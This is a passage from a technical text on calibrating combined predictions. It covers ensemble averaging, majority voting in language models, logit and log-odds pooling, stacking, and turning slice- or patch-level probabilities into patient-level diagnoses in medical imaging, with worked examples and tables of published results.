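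Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on six text classification datasets, using either all of the training data or a tenth of it. The members were fine-tuned language models with 17 million to 770 million parameters. They built ensembles of 5 and 50 models greedily, repeatedly adding whichever model lowered the validation log loss most. In all 12 settings, the 50-member ensemble with JUCAL had a lower log loss than every ensemble without it, including those with a temperature fitted after averaging. Most of the differences were statistically significant. The log loss fell by up to 15% for ensembles of 50 and by up to 30% for ensembles of 5.

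On most datasets, five members with JUCAL also did better than 50 members with an ordinary temperature, and took about a tenth of the compute to run. The gain was especially large on DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries. There, five models with JUCAL, trained on a tenth of the data, had a lower average log loss than 50 models without JUCAL, trained on all of it.

These results do not show how much of the gain comes from better calibration. JUCAL can give different probabilities to two inputs with the same average, so it can improve the probabilities by reducing the grouping loss as well as the calibration error. Heiss and colleagues found that it ranked predictions by certainty better than the uncorrected average did, which an ordinary temperature rarely achieved. The tests used fairly large calibration sets, so it remains open how well two constants work with a few hundred cases.

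### Dropout and other approximate Bayesian averages

Some methods use less computation by averaging predictions without training many separate networks. Monte Carlo dropout trains one network and switches off random parts of it at prediction time, so each pass gives a slightly different prediction. SWAG fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights a network passes through late in training, then draws new networks from it. Both approximate a Bayesian average, which combines the predictions from all possible weights in proportion to how plausible those weights are given the training data.

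The arithmetic of averaging is the same wherever the members come from. Rahaman and Thiery trained models with mixup on the full CIFAR datasets and, for each method, compared 20 individual models with their average. The table gives ECE in percentage points.

| Method | CIFAR-10, single | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-100, single | CIFAR-100, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
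| Monte Carlo dropout | 6.6 | 7.6 | 4.9 | 9.1 |

Averaging increased the calibration error every time. Mixup had probably already made the single models underconfident, so the table provides little evidence about overconfident networks. The same methods could improve calibration in those networks.

In theory, a Bayesian average is calibrated if the model and the initial assumptions about its weights are right. This is consistent with the theorem on averages because the individual draws of the weights then give overconfident predictions. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and nobody has tossed it yet. One draw from this distribution might be 90% and another 20%, but over many such coins, heads comes up half the time whatever the draw. The draws are too extreme, but their average of 50% is right. Temperature scaling each draw first would move it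 to 50% and leave the average unchanged. With real networks, scaling each draw separately removes the spread that a correct Bayesian average relies on.

In practice, nobody knows the right assumptions for a large network, and the approximations are rough. How much the members differ can depend on details such as the starting values of their weights. Fredsgaard and Schmidt tested BatchEnsemble with four members that share most of their weights. When the unshared weights started out nearly equal, the members hardly disagreed and their average had an ECE of 5.8 points. When those weights started as random signs, the members disagreed about 15 times as much and the ECE was 2.0 points, close to the 1.4 points of a standard ensemble. One therefore can't tell from theory or the method's name whether such an average is overconfident or underconfident. As with a deep ensemble, one has to compare the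 average's confidence with its accuracy on held-out data, using the same number of passes or members as in later use, and fit any temperature to the average itself.

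## Votes, averaged logits, products and learned combinations

People combine models by averaging their probabilities or logits, multiplying their probabilities, counting votes, or fitting a combination rule to labelled data. These methods can produce very different probabilities from the same model outputs. When two models both give an event a probability of 80%, the right combined probability can be 80%, 94% or 99%, depending on how their evidence is related.

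### Majority voting

In a majority vote, each member votes for the class it gives the highest probability, and the class with the most votes wins. People often use the winner's share of the votes as a confidence, but this share is not a probability, because the votes leave out how high each member's probability was. Suppose five members choose between two classes. If all five give class 1 a probability of 0.6, it gets all the votes although its mean probability is only 0.6. If three give class 1 a probability of 0.51 and the other two give it 0.01, it wins with 60% of the votes, but its mean probability is only 0.31.

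How often the winner is right depends on how the members' mistakes are related. Suppose the two classes are equally common and each of the five members is right 60% of the time, whichever class is true. If they all make the same mistakes, they always agree, and the winner is right 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, each member's vote multiplies the odds of the class it names by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and opposing votes cancel. The winner is then right 88% of the time after a 5–0 vote, 77% after a 4–1 vote and 60% after a 3–2 vote.

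The probability that a majority is right depends on the number of voters as well as the vote share. If five independent members are each right 60% of the time, a 3–2 majority is also right 60% of the time. With 100 such members, a 60–40 majority leads by 20 votes, so the odds that it is right are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, which is a probability of 99.97%.

Vote shares can be recalibrated on held-out cases like any other score. With five members and two classes, the winner's share can only be 60%, 80% or 100%, so recalibration only requires measuring how often the winner is correct at each of these three shares, which takes little data. Recalibration cannot recover information lost in voting, such as whether a member gave its chosen class a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

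### Repeated answers from a language model

Voting is common with language models because text answers can't be averaged. In a method called self-consistency, a user samples several answers to the same question and keeps the most frequent one. All the votes come from one model, so the vote share estimates how likely the model is to give that answer. More samples make this estimate more precise, but do not bring it closer to the probability that the answer is right. In the earlier calculation about rewards, training raised the probability of an answer from 70% to 99%, although the answer was right only 70% of the time. Ten samples from such a model would all give that answer about 90% of the time.

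*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared vote shares with correctness in twelve settings. The rank correlation was positive in all of them but never above 0.6. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, when at least 80% of the sampled answers agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and 50% for a smaller "nano" model. GPT-4.1's vote shares were also the worst calibrated on these questions, so a larger model did not solve the problem, though newer models may do better.

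Voting can even lower accuracy. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 30% of samples and gives one particular wrong answer in 45%. A vote over many samples will almost always pick that wrong answer, so accuracy on the question falls from 30% to nearly zero. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that majority voting hurts small language models on most hard science problems.

### Averaging logits

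Another rule averages each class's logit over the members and then applies the softmax. A member's logit is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that is the same for every class, and the softmax ignores such constants. Averaging logits therefore amounts to taking a geometric mean of the probabilities:

p(k) = (1/Z) · Πₘ pₘ(k)^(1/M)

Here pₘ(k) is the probability that member m gives to class k, M is the number of members, and Z is the sum of the geometric means over all classes. Statisticians call this rule the logarithmic pool.

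If all members give the same probabilities, the logarithmic pool leaves them unchanged. With two classes, if the members favour the same class with different strengths, the pool is more confident than a plain average. For example, if two members give that class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.6, the plain average is 0.795 and the logarithmic pool gives 0.92. The pool's confidence can exceed the mean confidence of its members, which is impossible for averaged probabilities.

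A single member can also veto a class. Suppose four members give class 1 a probability of 0.9. The pooled probability is 0.59 if a fifth member gives it 0.001, 0.27 if the fifth gives it one in a million, and zero if the fifth gives it exactly zero. The plain average is 0.72 in all three cases.

With more than two classes, vetoes can raise the confidence in a class that no member was sure of. If one member outputs (0.5, 0.49, 0.01) and another outputs (0.5, 0.01, 0.49), the plain average is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), but the pool gives (0.78, 0.11, 0.11). The higher confidence makes sense if each member has good evidence against the class it rejects, but if a rejection comes from overfitting, the pool can be confidently wrong.

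The logarithmic pool has its own guarantee for the log loss. Taking the logarithm of the formula gives, for every single case,

log loss of the pool = mean log loss of the members + log Z

A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, and the arithmetic means sum to 1 over the classes, so Z is at most 1 and log Z is never positive. In the three-class example, Z is 0.64, and the pool's loss is 0.45 below the members' mean loss whichever class is true. The plain average can still have a higher or lower loss than the pool. Its loss is 0.69 against the pool's 0.25 if class 1 is true, and 1.39 against 2.21 if class 2 is true. The pool's loss is higher for class 2 because one member gave that class a probability near zero.

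Averaging logits does not preserve calibration either. In the earlier example with two calibrated scores and four groups of cases, it gives the same wrong probabilities as the plain average.

### Averaged probabilities and averaged logits in image segmentation

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel of an image or voxel of a 3D scan. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of average on three segmentation tasks: finding roads in aerial photographs, outlining brain tumours in MRI scans, and labelling street scenes with 20 classes. Each ensemble had five networks that differed only in their random seeds. They fitted the temperature on 50 held-out images and repeated this with three random splits.

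The table shows the results before and after temperature scaling of the combined output. The Dice score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, and 100% is perfect. ECE is in percentage points.

| Task | What was averaged | Dice score | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | Probabilities | 76.7% | 0.085 → 0.068 | 1.5 → 0.8 |
| Roads | Logits | 76.7% | 0.088 → 0.068 | 1.6 → 0.9 |
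| Brain tumours | Probabilities | 76.0% | 0.522 → 0.025 | 34.0 → 0.5 |
| Brain tumours | Logits | 76.9% | 0.523 → 0.029 | 34.0 → 0.7 |
| Street scenes | Probabilities | 78.1% | 0.377 → 0.326 | 4.4 → 1.1 |
| Street scenes | Logits | 79.4% | 0.434 → 0.338 | 5.8 → 1.2 |

Averaging logits gave slightly better segmentations on two tasks, but averaging probabilities gave better or equal log loss and ECE on all three. On street scenes, a single network had an ECE of 6.3 points, and averaging logits barely improved on this. That would be expected if the networks were overconfident, since averaging logits lowers confidence less than averaging probabilities does. Temperature scaling removed most of the difference between the two averages and mattered much more than the choice between them.

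The large improvement on brain tumours is partly misleading because most voxels in these scans are easy background, and they dominate both the log loss and the ECE. Kirscher and colleagues also computed a calibration error that weights every confidence range equally. By that measure, temperature scaling raised the error of the averaged probabilities from 8.7 to 14.6 points.

More flexible corrections improved some probabilities but made the segmentations worse. On street scenes, matrix scaling of the averaged logits lowered the log loss only to 0.404 and cut the Dice score from 79.4% to 73.4%. Part of the problem was that the matrix's output depended on a constant shared by all of a pixel's logits, which the softmax ignores and which varied from pixel to pixel. Two versions that avoided this problem had log losses of 0.324 and 0.328, but their Dice scores were only 70.4% and 72.8%.

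Kirscher and colleagues prove that if matrix scaling never changes a predicted class, it is the same as temperature scaling. To get more flexibility, they fitted a separate matrix for each predicted class, restricted so that the class remains the prediction. On street scenes, this lowered the log loss of the averaged probabilities to 0.314 and left the Dice score at 78.1%. Fitting the method's 8,020 parameters is feasible with 50 images because each image contains many labelled pixels.

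The choice of combination rule can matter more when the members are of different kinds. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) combined networks that each use one type of input. Averaging logits gave the highest accuracy at every ensemble size, and averaging uncalibrated probabilities gave the lowest. Averaging probabilities after fitting one temperature per input type came in between. These temperatures can help by putting dissimilar members on a common scale, although calibrating similar members separately tends to make their average underconfident.

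### Adding log odds

Averaging suits members that repeat the same evidence. If they have separate evidence, their log odds should be added instead. Suppose an event starts with an even chance, and each of two pieces of evidence alone would raise its probability to 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If the two are independent given the outcome, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. But if the second repeats the first, the probability stays at 0.8.

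When the event does not start at even odds, one also has to account for the prior, its probability before anyone sees the evidence. By Bayes' rule, each member's odds are the prior odds multiplied by the strength of that member's evidence. Multiplying the odds of M members therefore counts the prior M times, and M − 1 of these have to come out again:

log odds = Σₘ log(pₘ / (1 − pₘ)) − (M − 1) · log(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

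Here p₀ is the prior. With more than two classes, the rule multiplies the members' probabilities for each class, divides the product by that class's prior raised to the power M − 1, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

For example, suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and two independent tests would each, alone, raise a patient's risk to 30%. Each test multiplies the odds by about 3.9, so both together give odds of 1.65 to 1, or a probability of 62%. Averaging the two probabilities gives 30%. Adding the log odds without correcting for the prior gives 16%, which is lower than the risk from either test alone.

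*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) measures how extreme a forecast is by its distance from the prior, not from 50%. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast is therefore more extreme than a 30% forecast. The paper points out that several popular methods for making averages more extreme ignore the prior or assume it is 50%.

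The difference between adding and averaging also matters in training. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) studied networks that decode speech from brain recordings, using several recordings for each prediction. Some networks learned from the log loss of the averaged logits, and others learned from each recording separately. When tested on single recordings, the networks trained on averaged logits had an ECE between 5.8 and 89.9 points, depending on the task, while those trained on separate recordings stayed below 16 points. The difference may come from the scale of the logits. If ten recordings carry independent evidence and the prior is even, their log odds should be added. An average equals that sum only if each recording's logits are ten times as large as its evidence justifies.

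### What the probabilities do not reveal

The members' probabilities alone are not enough to decide whether to add or average. In an example based on one from Lichtendahl and colleagues, two analysts forecast whether a borrower will default. Both start by considering every default rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. Each then sees the records of two past loans that both defaulted. After s defaults in n loans, the probability of another default is (s + 1)/(n + 2), so both analysts report 3/4. The right combined forecast depends on whether they saw the same loans.

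| Loans the analysts saw | Combined record | Right forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Four different loans | 4 of 4 defaulted | 83% |
| One loan in common | 3 of 3 defaulted | 80% |
| The same two loans | 2 of 2 defaulted | 75% |

Adding the log odds would give 90%, which is too high even for four different loans. The formula is valid only if the evidence is independent once the outcome is known, but these loans all depend on the same unknown default rate.

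The right forecast can also be closer to the prior than the average is. Suppose both analysts saw the same loan default, the first also saw another default, and the second also saw a loan repaid. They report 75% and 50%, which average 62.5%. Together they have seen two defaults in three loans, so the right forecast is 60%.

In other cases, even adding the log odds is too cautious. In the earlier example, where two forecasters each see one of two independent quantities, the combined probability should be 99% when both report 80%, but adding the log odds gives only 94%. Gneiting and Ranjan show that the right rule here applies the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function to each probability, adds the results with weights above 1, and converts the sum back to a probability. An average cannot match this rule because its weights sum to 1.

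Lichtendahl and colleagues also derive a family of rules that covers the range between averaging and adding. If M members have equally good information and the correlation between any two is ρ, each member's transformed probability gets a weight of

1 / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

apart from a scale factor. For five members, the weight is 1 if ρ is zero, 0.25 if ρ is 0.75, and 0.2 if ρ is 1. A weight of 1 means adding and a weight of 0.2 means averaging, so even a correlation of 0.75 brings the rule close to an average.

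Networks trained on the same data share most of their information. If five such networks each gave a probability of 0.8, adding their log odds would give odds of 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%, with very little new evidence to support the higher confidence.

### Fitting a curve to the average

Labelled cases show how the members' evidence overlaps, at least on average. The simplest fitted rules take the average probability and pass it through a curve. In the beta-transformed linear pool, which Ranjan and Gneiting introduced in 2010, the new probability of a yes-or-no event is

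q = B(w₁p₁ + … + w_M p_M)

where the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, and B is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution with parameters α and β. If both parameters are 1, the curve is a straight line and nothing changes. If both are 5, an average of 0.25 becomes 0.05 and an average of 0.75 becomes 0.95. Unequal parameters allow the curve to push probabilities away from a point other than 0.5, which is useful when the event is rare.

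Another common curve is p̄ᵃ / (p̄ᵃ + (1 − p̄)ᵃ), where p̄ is the average probability. For a yes-or-no event, using it is the same as averaging and then scaling with a temperature of 1/a. Lichtendahl and colleagues note that the curve for a = 2.5 is hard to distinguish from the beta curve with both parameters at 5.

With equal weights, the beta-transformed pool has two parameters to fit, as many as Platt scaling, so it needs about as much data. However, it gives the same output for all cases with the same average. Suppose that whenever models A and B disagree, one outputs 0.9 and the other 0.1, and A is right 80% of the time. The average is always 0.5 in these cases. If A outputs 0.9 in half of them and 0.1 in the other half, the event happens half the time, so the corrected average is still 0.5. A rule that uses both outputs can predict 0.8 when A outputs 0.9 and 0.2 when A outputs 0.1, which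 lowers the Brier score on these cases from 0.25 to 0.16.

### Fitted weights and stacking

Fitted weights let the better members count for more. One method fits the weights of a linear pool by minimizing log loss on held-out data. This requires estimating only M − 1 numbers, but the result is still a weighted average of probabilities, so it is underconfident if the members are calibrated and differ.

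Stacking goes further and treats the members' outputs as the inputs of a second model. For a yes-or-no event, the second model is often a logistic regression on the log odds:

log odds = c + Σₘ aₘ · log(pₘ / (1 − pₘ))

This rule has M + 1 parameters and includes several earlier rules as special cases. It averages the logits when every aₘ is 1/M and c is 0. It adds the log odds and removes the extra copies of the prior when every aₘ is 1 and c is chosen suitably. It can also give zero weight to a member that repeats another. Fitting the parameters to data selects among these possibilities, so there is no need to guess how much the members' evidence overlaps.

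As Charpentier and Fernandes Machado describe it, the ideal stacked model gives the true rate of the event for each combination of member outputs, whereas the ideal correction of an average gives only the true rate for each value of the average. Stacking can therefore reduce the grouping loss as well as the calibration error. It has no such advantage when the average already contains all the relevant information in the member outputs, as in the four-group example.

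Lichtendahl and colleagues tested several rules for combining predictions from a logistic regression, a random forest and a set of boosted decision trees. They used data on about 1.06 million home loans from 2007, of which 8.5% defaulted, and on 72,983 used cars, of which 12.3% were defective. They used ten-fold cross-validation to get predictions for cases the models had not trained on, then fitted the rules on nine folds and tested them on the tenth.

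| Prediction | Log loss, loans | Log loss, cars |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model (boosted trees) | 0.2337 | 0.2946 |
| Plain average | 0.2347 | 0.2966 |
| Linear pool with fitted weights | 0.2330 | 0.2932 |
| Beta-transformed linear pool | 0.2359 | 0.2953 |
| Combined log odds, no constant | 0.2329 | 0.2928 |
| Generalised probit ensemble | 0.2327 | 0.2925 |

The generalised probit ensemble is a form of stacking that adds a constant and replaces the log odds with an adjustable transformation. It had the lowest log loss on both datasets, but its lead over the simpler rules was tiny. The researchers also chose the shape of the transformation by how well it performed on the test parts, which gave the ensemble a slight advantage. The plain average did worse than the best single model on both datasets.

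The beta-transformed pool did worse than the linear pool with fitted weights, which is odd because the transform could have left that pool unchanged. Overfitting is unlikely with only two extra parameters and a million loans. The two pools also ranked the cases equally well, with the same AUC to four decimals, so the worse result probably came from how the curve was fitted or restricted.

The fitted stacking weights summed to 1.06 for the loans and 1.08 for the cars. The sum would be 1 for an average and 3 for adding three independent pieces of evidence, so values near 1 are expected for models trained on the same data. The ensemble moved the average away from the base rate in only about 80% of cases, so doing this to every average would have been a mistake.

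Stacking tends to help less on small datasets. On one split of the German credit data, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado estimated a squared calibration error of 0.006 for stacking and 0.013 for the plain average, but over 100 splits the plain average had a slightly lower log loss.

The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of classes. If the second model can use every member's logit for every class, five members require 510 parameters for 10 classes and 50,100 for 100 classes. By the earlier approximation that each parameter adds 1/(2n) to the log loss, fitting 510 parameters on 5,000 cases adds about 0.05, which can cancel the gain. Fitting one weight per member adds 0.0005. Penalties on large weights, as in structured matrix scaling, allow a flexibility between these two extremes.

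Giving each member its own weight helps little in deep ensembles whose members differ only in their random initialization, since no member is likely to be much better than the others. The useful information is how much the members disagree on each case. JUCAL, the two-constant method described earlier, uses this disagreement without learning anything specific to each member.

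## From slices and patches to one probability for the whole case

All members of an ensemble estimate the same probability from the same input. The slices of a CT scan show different parts of a patient, but the question is usually about the whole patient. Two slices can have very different probabilities of showing a tumour, and both probabilities can be correct, because the tumour may appear in only one of them. The same is true of patches cut from a microscope slide that is too large to process at once. In this section, a unit is a single slice, patch or view, and a case is the patient, scan or slide it comes from.

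A pooling rule turns the unit probabilities into one number for the case. Even if every unit probability is calibrated, this number can be far from the probability that the case is positive.

### Mean, maximum and at least one

Suppose a head scan has 20 slices, and a network estimates the probability that each slice shows bleeding. Two slices get 0.95 and the other 18 get 0.05. The patient has a bleed if at least one slice shows one. Three common rules give very different answers:

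| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) · Σᵢ pᵢ | 0.14 |
| Maximum | largest pᵢ | 0.95 |
| At least one | 1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢ) | 0.999 |

The mean estimates the share of slices that show bleeding. The probabilities add up to 2.8, so the expected number of positive slices is 2.8 out of 20, or 14%. This holds whether or not the slices are independent, because expected values always add. The mean is suitable for estimating how much of a lung is diseased, for example, but it is not the probability that the patient has a bleed. It also falls if the scan includes more healthy tissue. Adding 20 slices at 0.05 each would lower it from 0.14 to 0.095.

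Some studies report the mean as the patient's probability anyway. *Harnessing Native-Resolution 2D Embeddings for Lung Cancer Classification* does so for chest CT, though it notes that a single malignant slice is enough for a diagnosis, which supports using the other two rules. The mean was the most accurate rule tested, with a threshold tuned on validation data. Tuning the threshold can compensate when every probability is too low, so good accuracy does not show that the mean is a probability of cancer.

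The at-least-one formula multiplies the chances that each slice is negative, which gives the chance that all of them are, and subtracts the result from 1. It is also known as noisy-OR and comes from models of causes and effects. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (2013) gives two conditions for it: each cause can produce the effect alone, and the chance that it does so is independent of the other causes. The paper also recommends a base rate p₀ for all causes not on the list, which changes the formula to

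1 − (1 − p₀) · Πᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

*Evaluate the Malignancy of Pulmonary Nodules* (2017) built this "leaky" version into a neural network for lung nodules. If two nodules have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 and the base rate is 0.01, the patient's probability of cancer is 0.29. *Split the Labor* (2026) points out that the formula adds values of log(1 − p), not log odds, so even a slice with a probability of 0.01 raises the result slightly.

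### Dependence between slices

Now suppose all 20 slices have a probability of 0.05. The patient's probability depends on how the slices are related:

| Relation between the slices | Chance that at least one is positive |
|---|---|
| All positive or all negative together | 5% |
| Independent | 64% |
| Exactly one positive slice in every patient, at an unknown position | 100% |

The slice probabilities are correct in all three rows, so they alone cannot determine the case probability. In general, the case probability lies between the largest unit probability and the sum of the unit probabilities, capped at 1. Taking the maximum therefore gives the lowest possible case probability, provided each slice probability already accounts for everything known about the patient.

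Real slices fall between the first two rows. Neighbouring slices show much of the same anatomy, a bleed usually extends over several of them, and a metal implant can cause the same false alarm in all of them. The at-least-one formula counts each repeated finding as new evidence.

Treating slices as independent also makes the patient's probability depend on the number of slices. If each slice scores 0.05, the chance of at least one positive is 64% with 20 slices and 95% with 60. A hospital that replaced 5 mm slices with slices a third as thick would see this increase for the same head if each slice still scored 0.05.

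Sometimes the extra slices are exact copies. Jang, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Model to Predict Pseudoprogression Versus Progression in Glioblastoma Using MRI*, used a network that takes nine brain slices. For scans with thick slices, they selected three and entered each one three times. Their network learned how to combine the nine, but the at-least-one formula would count the copies as new slices. If three slices each have a probability of 0.2, the formula gives 0.49 for the case, but it gives 0.87 if each slice is entered three times.

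### Calibrated slices, miscalibrated patients

The maximum does not multiply anything, so it avoids this problem, but it can still be badly miscalibrated when every slice score is calibrated. Consider 1,000 patients with 20 slices each:

| Patients | Slices with a score of 0.9 | Are those slices positive? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ill | 9 per patient | all of them |
| 100 healthy | 1 per patient | none of them |
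| 800 healthy | none | – |

Of the 1,000 slices that score 0.9, 900 are positive. All other slices score 0 and are negative, so the slice scores are perfectly calibrated. However, 200 patients have a maximum slice score of 0.9, and only half of them are ill.

The mismatch arises because the calibration check counts slices, so an ill patient with nine high-scoring slices has nine times the weight of a healthy patient with one false alarm. The at-least-one formula does no better here, since it also gives that healthy patient 0.9. Averaging the three highest scores would separate the two groups completely, giving 0.9 to ill patients and 0.3 to healthy patients with a false alarm, but neither number is the right probability.

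*A multi-task segFormer framework for lesion segmentation and cerebral palsy classification* (Huang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) shows the same trade-off in real MRI scans of 90 infants who developed cerebral palsy and 153 who did not. Each scan had 14 to 18 slices, and most of the affected infants had lesions in only three to five of them. Calling an infant positive if any slice was positive missed 5 affected infants and raised 41 false alarms. Averaging the three highest slice probabilities reduced the false alarms to 14 but missed 15 affected infants. If each scan had 15 slices with independent errors, a false-alarm rate of only 2% per slice would be enough to produce about 41 false alarms.

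Averaging only the highest scores also did well in *Codebook-guided multi-cue normality modeling for pulmonary CT anomaly detection*. The AUC for telling abnormal from normal lungs was 0.866 with the mean of all slices, 0.882 with the maximum and 0.919 with the mean of the top tenth. Both studies measured how well the pooled scores sort patients, but not whether any of the scores can be used as a probability.

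### When units inherit the case's label

So far each slice has had its own label. Hospital records often contain only the diagnosis, so developers commonly give every patch the label of its slide and train a network on those labels. The network's output then estimates the probability that the slide is positive given the patch, rather than the probability that the patch itself shows disease.

Suppose half of all slides come from ill patients, and each slide has 20 patches. On an ill patient's slide, 2 patches look abnormal and 18 look normal. On a healthy patient's slide, all 20 look normal. For every 38 normal-looking patches, 18 come from ill patients, so the best output for such a patch is 18/38, or 0.47. An abnormal patch gets 1. Pooling these outputs gives:

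| | Slide of an ill patient | Slide of a healthy patient |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Maximum | 1 | 0.47 |
| At least one | 1 | 0.999997 |
| Right probability | 1 | 0 |

Every patch output is calibrated as a forecast of the slide's label, but the mean of these outputs is still close to 50% for everyone. This is an extreme case of the underconfidence that averaging calibrated forecasts always produces. The at-least-one formula does not apply when patches inherit the slide's label, because the patches are no longer separate chances of finding disease.

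Giving every patch the slide's label is reasonable when the property is the same throughout the slide. *Piloting a Deep Learning Model for Predicting Nuclear BAP1 Immunohistochemical Expression* predicted whether eye tumours had kept the BAP1 protein, which is either present or absent throughout a slide. The researchers averaged the probabilities of all tumour patches, and the best model reached an AUC of 0.940 on 44 slides. When patches share a label in this way, they resemble the members of an ensemble, and their average needs recalibration for the same reason an ensemble's does.

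Results per slice, patch or lesion can look much better than results per patient. In *Prediction of hormone receptor status in breast cancer brain metastases*, the AUC for the receptor HER2 was 0.876 over about 2,568 lesions but 0.710 over the 217 patients, after each patient's lesion scores were averaged. The paper calls the drop an expected effect of the smaller sample and of the averages lying closer together. But a smaller sample makes an AUC less precise without lowering it on average, and scores lying closer together don't change the AUC if their order stays the same. Patients with many lesions may have dominated the per-lesion AUC.

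### Attention pooling

Multiple instance learning avoids unit labels altogether. As *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) describes it, a slide is a "bag" of patches, and only the bag has a label. The most common version uses attention:

1. A pretrained image network turns each patch into a list of numbers hᵢ, its features.
2. A small network gives each patch a score eᵢ, and a softmax over the patches turns the scores into weights aᵢ that sum to 1.
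3. The method adds up the weighted features, z = Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ.
4. A final layer turns z into one probability for the slide.

Training adjusts all the steps after the first together to minimise the loss on the slide's label. The output therefore directly estimates the case probability, and there are no patch probabilities to pool.

If the final layer is linear, the logit for the case is the weighted average of the logits the layer would give each patch alone. Suppose 2 of 20 patches would get a logit of 6 and the rest −2. With equal weights, the case gets a logit of −1.2, or a probability of 0.23. If the network puts 90% of the weight on the two suspicious patches, the logit is 5.2 and the probability 0.99. Entering every patch twice doesn't change the result, because the weights still sum to 1, but it would change the result of the at-least-one formula.

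The attention weights are not probabilities of disease, although people often display them as heat maps of where the disease is. In *GCE-MIL*, Li and Su (2026) note that training optimises attention for classifying the slide, not for finding the patches that support the diagnosis. When they removed the patches with the most attention, the predictions barely changed.

Learning the pooling rule does not guarantee calibration either, since the whole system is one large network and can be miscalibrated like any other. In *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026), an attention model for stomach biopsies had an ECE of 5.3 percentage points for its predicted class. Its probabilities of malignancy were too low by 10.8 points on average, and the researchers did not fit a temperature. *AHDMIL* (2025) found that calibration varied between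 methods that learn the pooling rule, and suggests that overfitting made some of them overconfident. Each slide supplies only one label, even if it has thousands of patches, so there is often little labelled data to prevent overfitting.

### Coeliac disease: twelve classifiers and several slides

Medical systems often combine several kinds of pooling. In *Generalisability of an adult-trained AI model to paediatric coeliac disease diagnosis* (2026), Jaeckle, Gillett and colleagues trained 12 classifiers on 9,958 slides of gut biopsies from 8,421 adults, 961 of whom had coeliac disease. All 12 use multiple instance learning. There are three designs, each trained four times with a different source of data left out each time.

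The system then recalibrates each classifier separately with a logistic regression and averages the 12 recalibrated probabilities to get the slide's probability. If a patient has several slides, the highest slide probability becomes the patient's probability.

To fit the recalibration, Jaeckle and colleagues used only the highest-scoring slide of each patient. This is sensible because it matches the maximum in the last step and counts each patient once. But it corrects each classifier separately, before their scores are averaged for each slide and the highest average becomes the patient's score. Suppose one classifier gives a patient's two slides 0.8 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.8. Each classifier's highest score is 0.8, but both slides average 0.6, so the patient's score is 0.6. Averaging calibrated classifiers also tends to produce underconfidence, and Jaeckle and colleagues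 did observe fewer extreme probabilities after averaging.

The test set consisted of 708 children from two other hospitals, 86 of them with coeliac disease. The ECE was 3.1 points, against 0.5 points in the adults, where the researchers had measured calibration on the same data as they used for the fit. The study's percentages and confidence intervals allow one to work out how many children fell into each of its five probability bands:

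| Predicted probability | Children | With coeliac disease | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 455 | 0 | 0% |
| 2% to 10% | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| 10% to 65% | 104 | 29 | 28% |
| 65% to 85% | 52 | 45 | 87% |
| 85% or more | 12 | 12 | 100% |

The system may be underconfident in two of the bands, though they contain too few children to be sure. None of the children given a probability between 2% and 10% had the disease, and it was slightly more common than predicted among those given 65% to 85%. A perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 2 points on this test set by chance, so the system is at least close to calibrated. Its predictions are also cautious, since only 12 of the 86 affected children received a probability of 85% or more. Fitting one more curve to the final patient probabilities would be an easy way to find out whether the last two steps did any harm.

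The choice between mean and maximum hardly affected the ranking of patients. In 113 patients with samples from two parts of the gut, the AUC was 96.6% with the mean of the two and 95.7% with the maximum, a difference consistent with chance. But the probabilities can differ a lot. A patient with 0.9 in one sample and 0.1 in the other gets 0.5 with the mean and 0.9 with the maximum.

### Leishmaniasis: from pixels to a slide

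In Ahmed, Mwalili and Elbashir (2026), *A lightweight deep learning framework for reliable microscopy-based diagnosis of cutaneous leishmaniasis*, the network estimates whether each of about 50,000 pixels in a microscope image belongs to a parasite. The study compared several ways of pooling these estimates into one score for the slide.

The mean pixel probability ranked slides almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.990, but was poorly calibrated. Its Brier score was 0.657, far worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%, and at a 50% threshold it detected fewer than 1% of the infected slides. The mean reflects how much of the image parasites cover, which is a small part, so it is low even for infected slides. The maximum pixel probability had an AUC of 1.000 and a Brier score of 0.031.

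Ahmed and colleagues chose the maximum and then fitted three recalibration methods to the slide scores on validation data. The counts in the last two columns are for a threshold of 50% and are derived from the study's percentages and confidence intervals.

| Recalibration | ECE (points) | Brier score | Infected slides found, of 143 | Uninfected slides cleared, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 0.089 | 126 | 9 |
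| Isotonic regression | 2.3 | 0.030 | 141 | 5 |
| Platt scaling | 4.6 | 0.039 | 143 | 0 |
| Temperature scaling | 15.6 | 0.084 | 126 | 9 |

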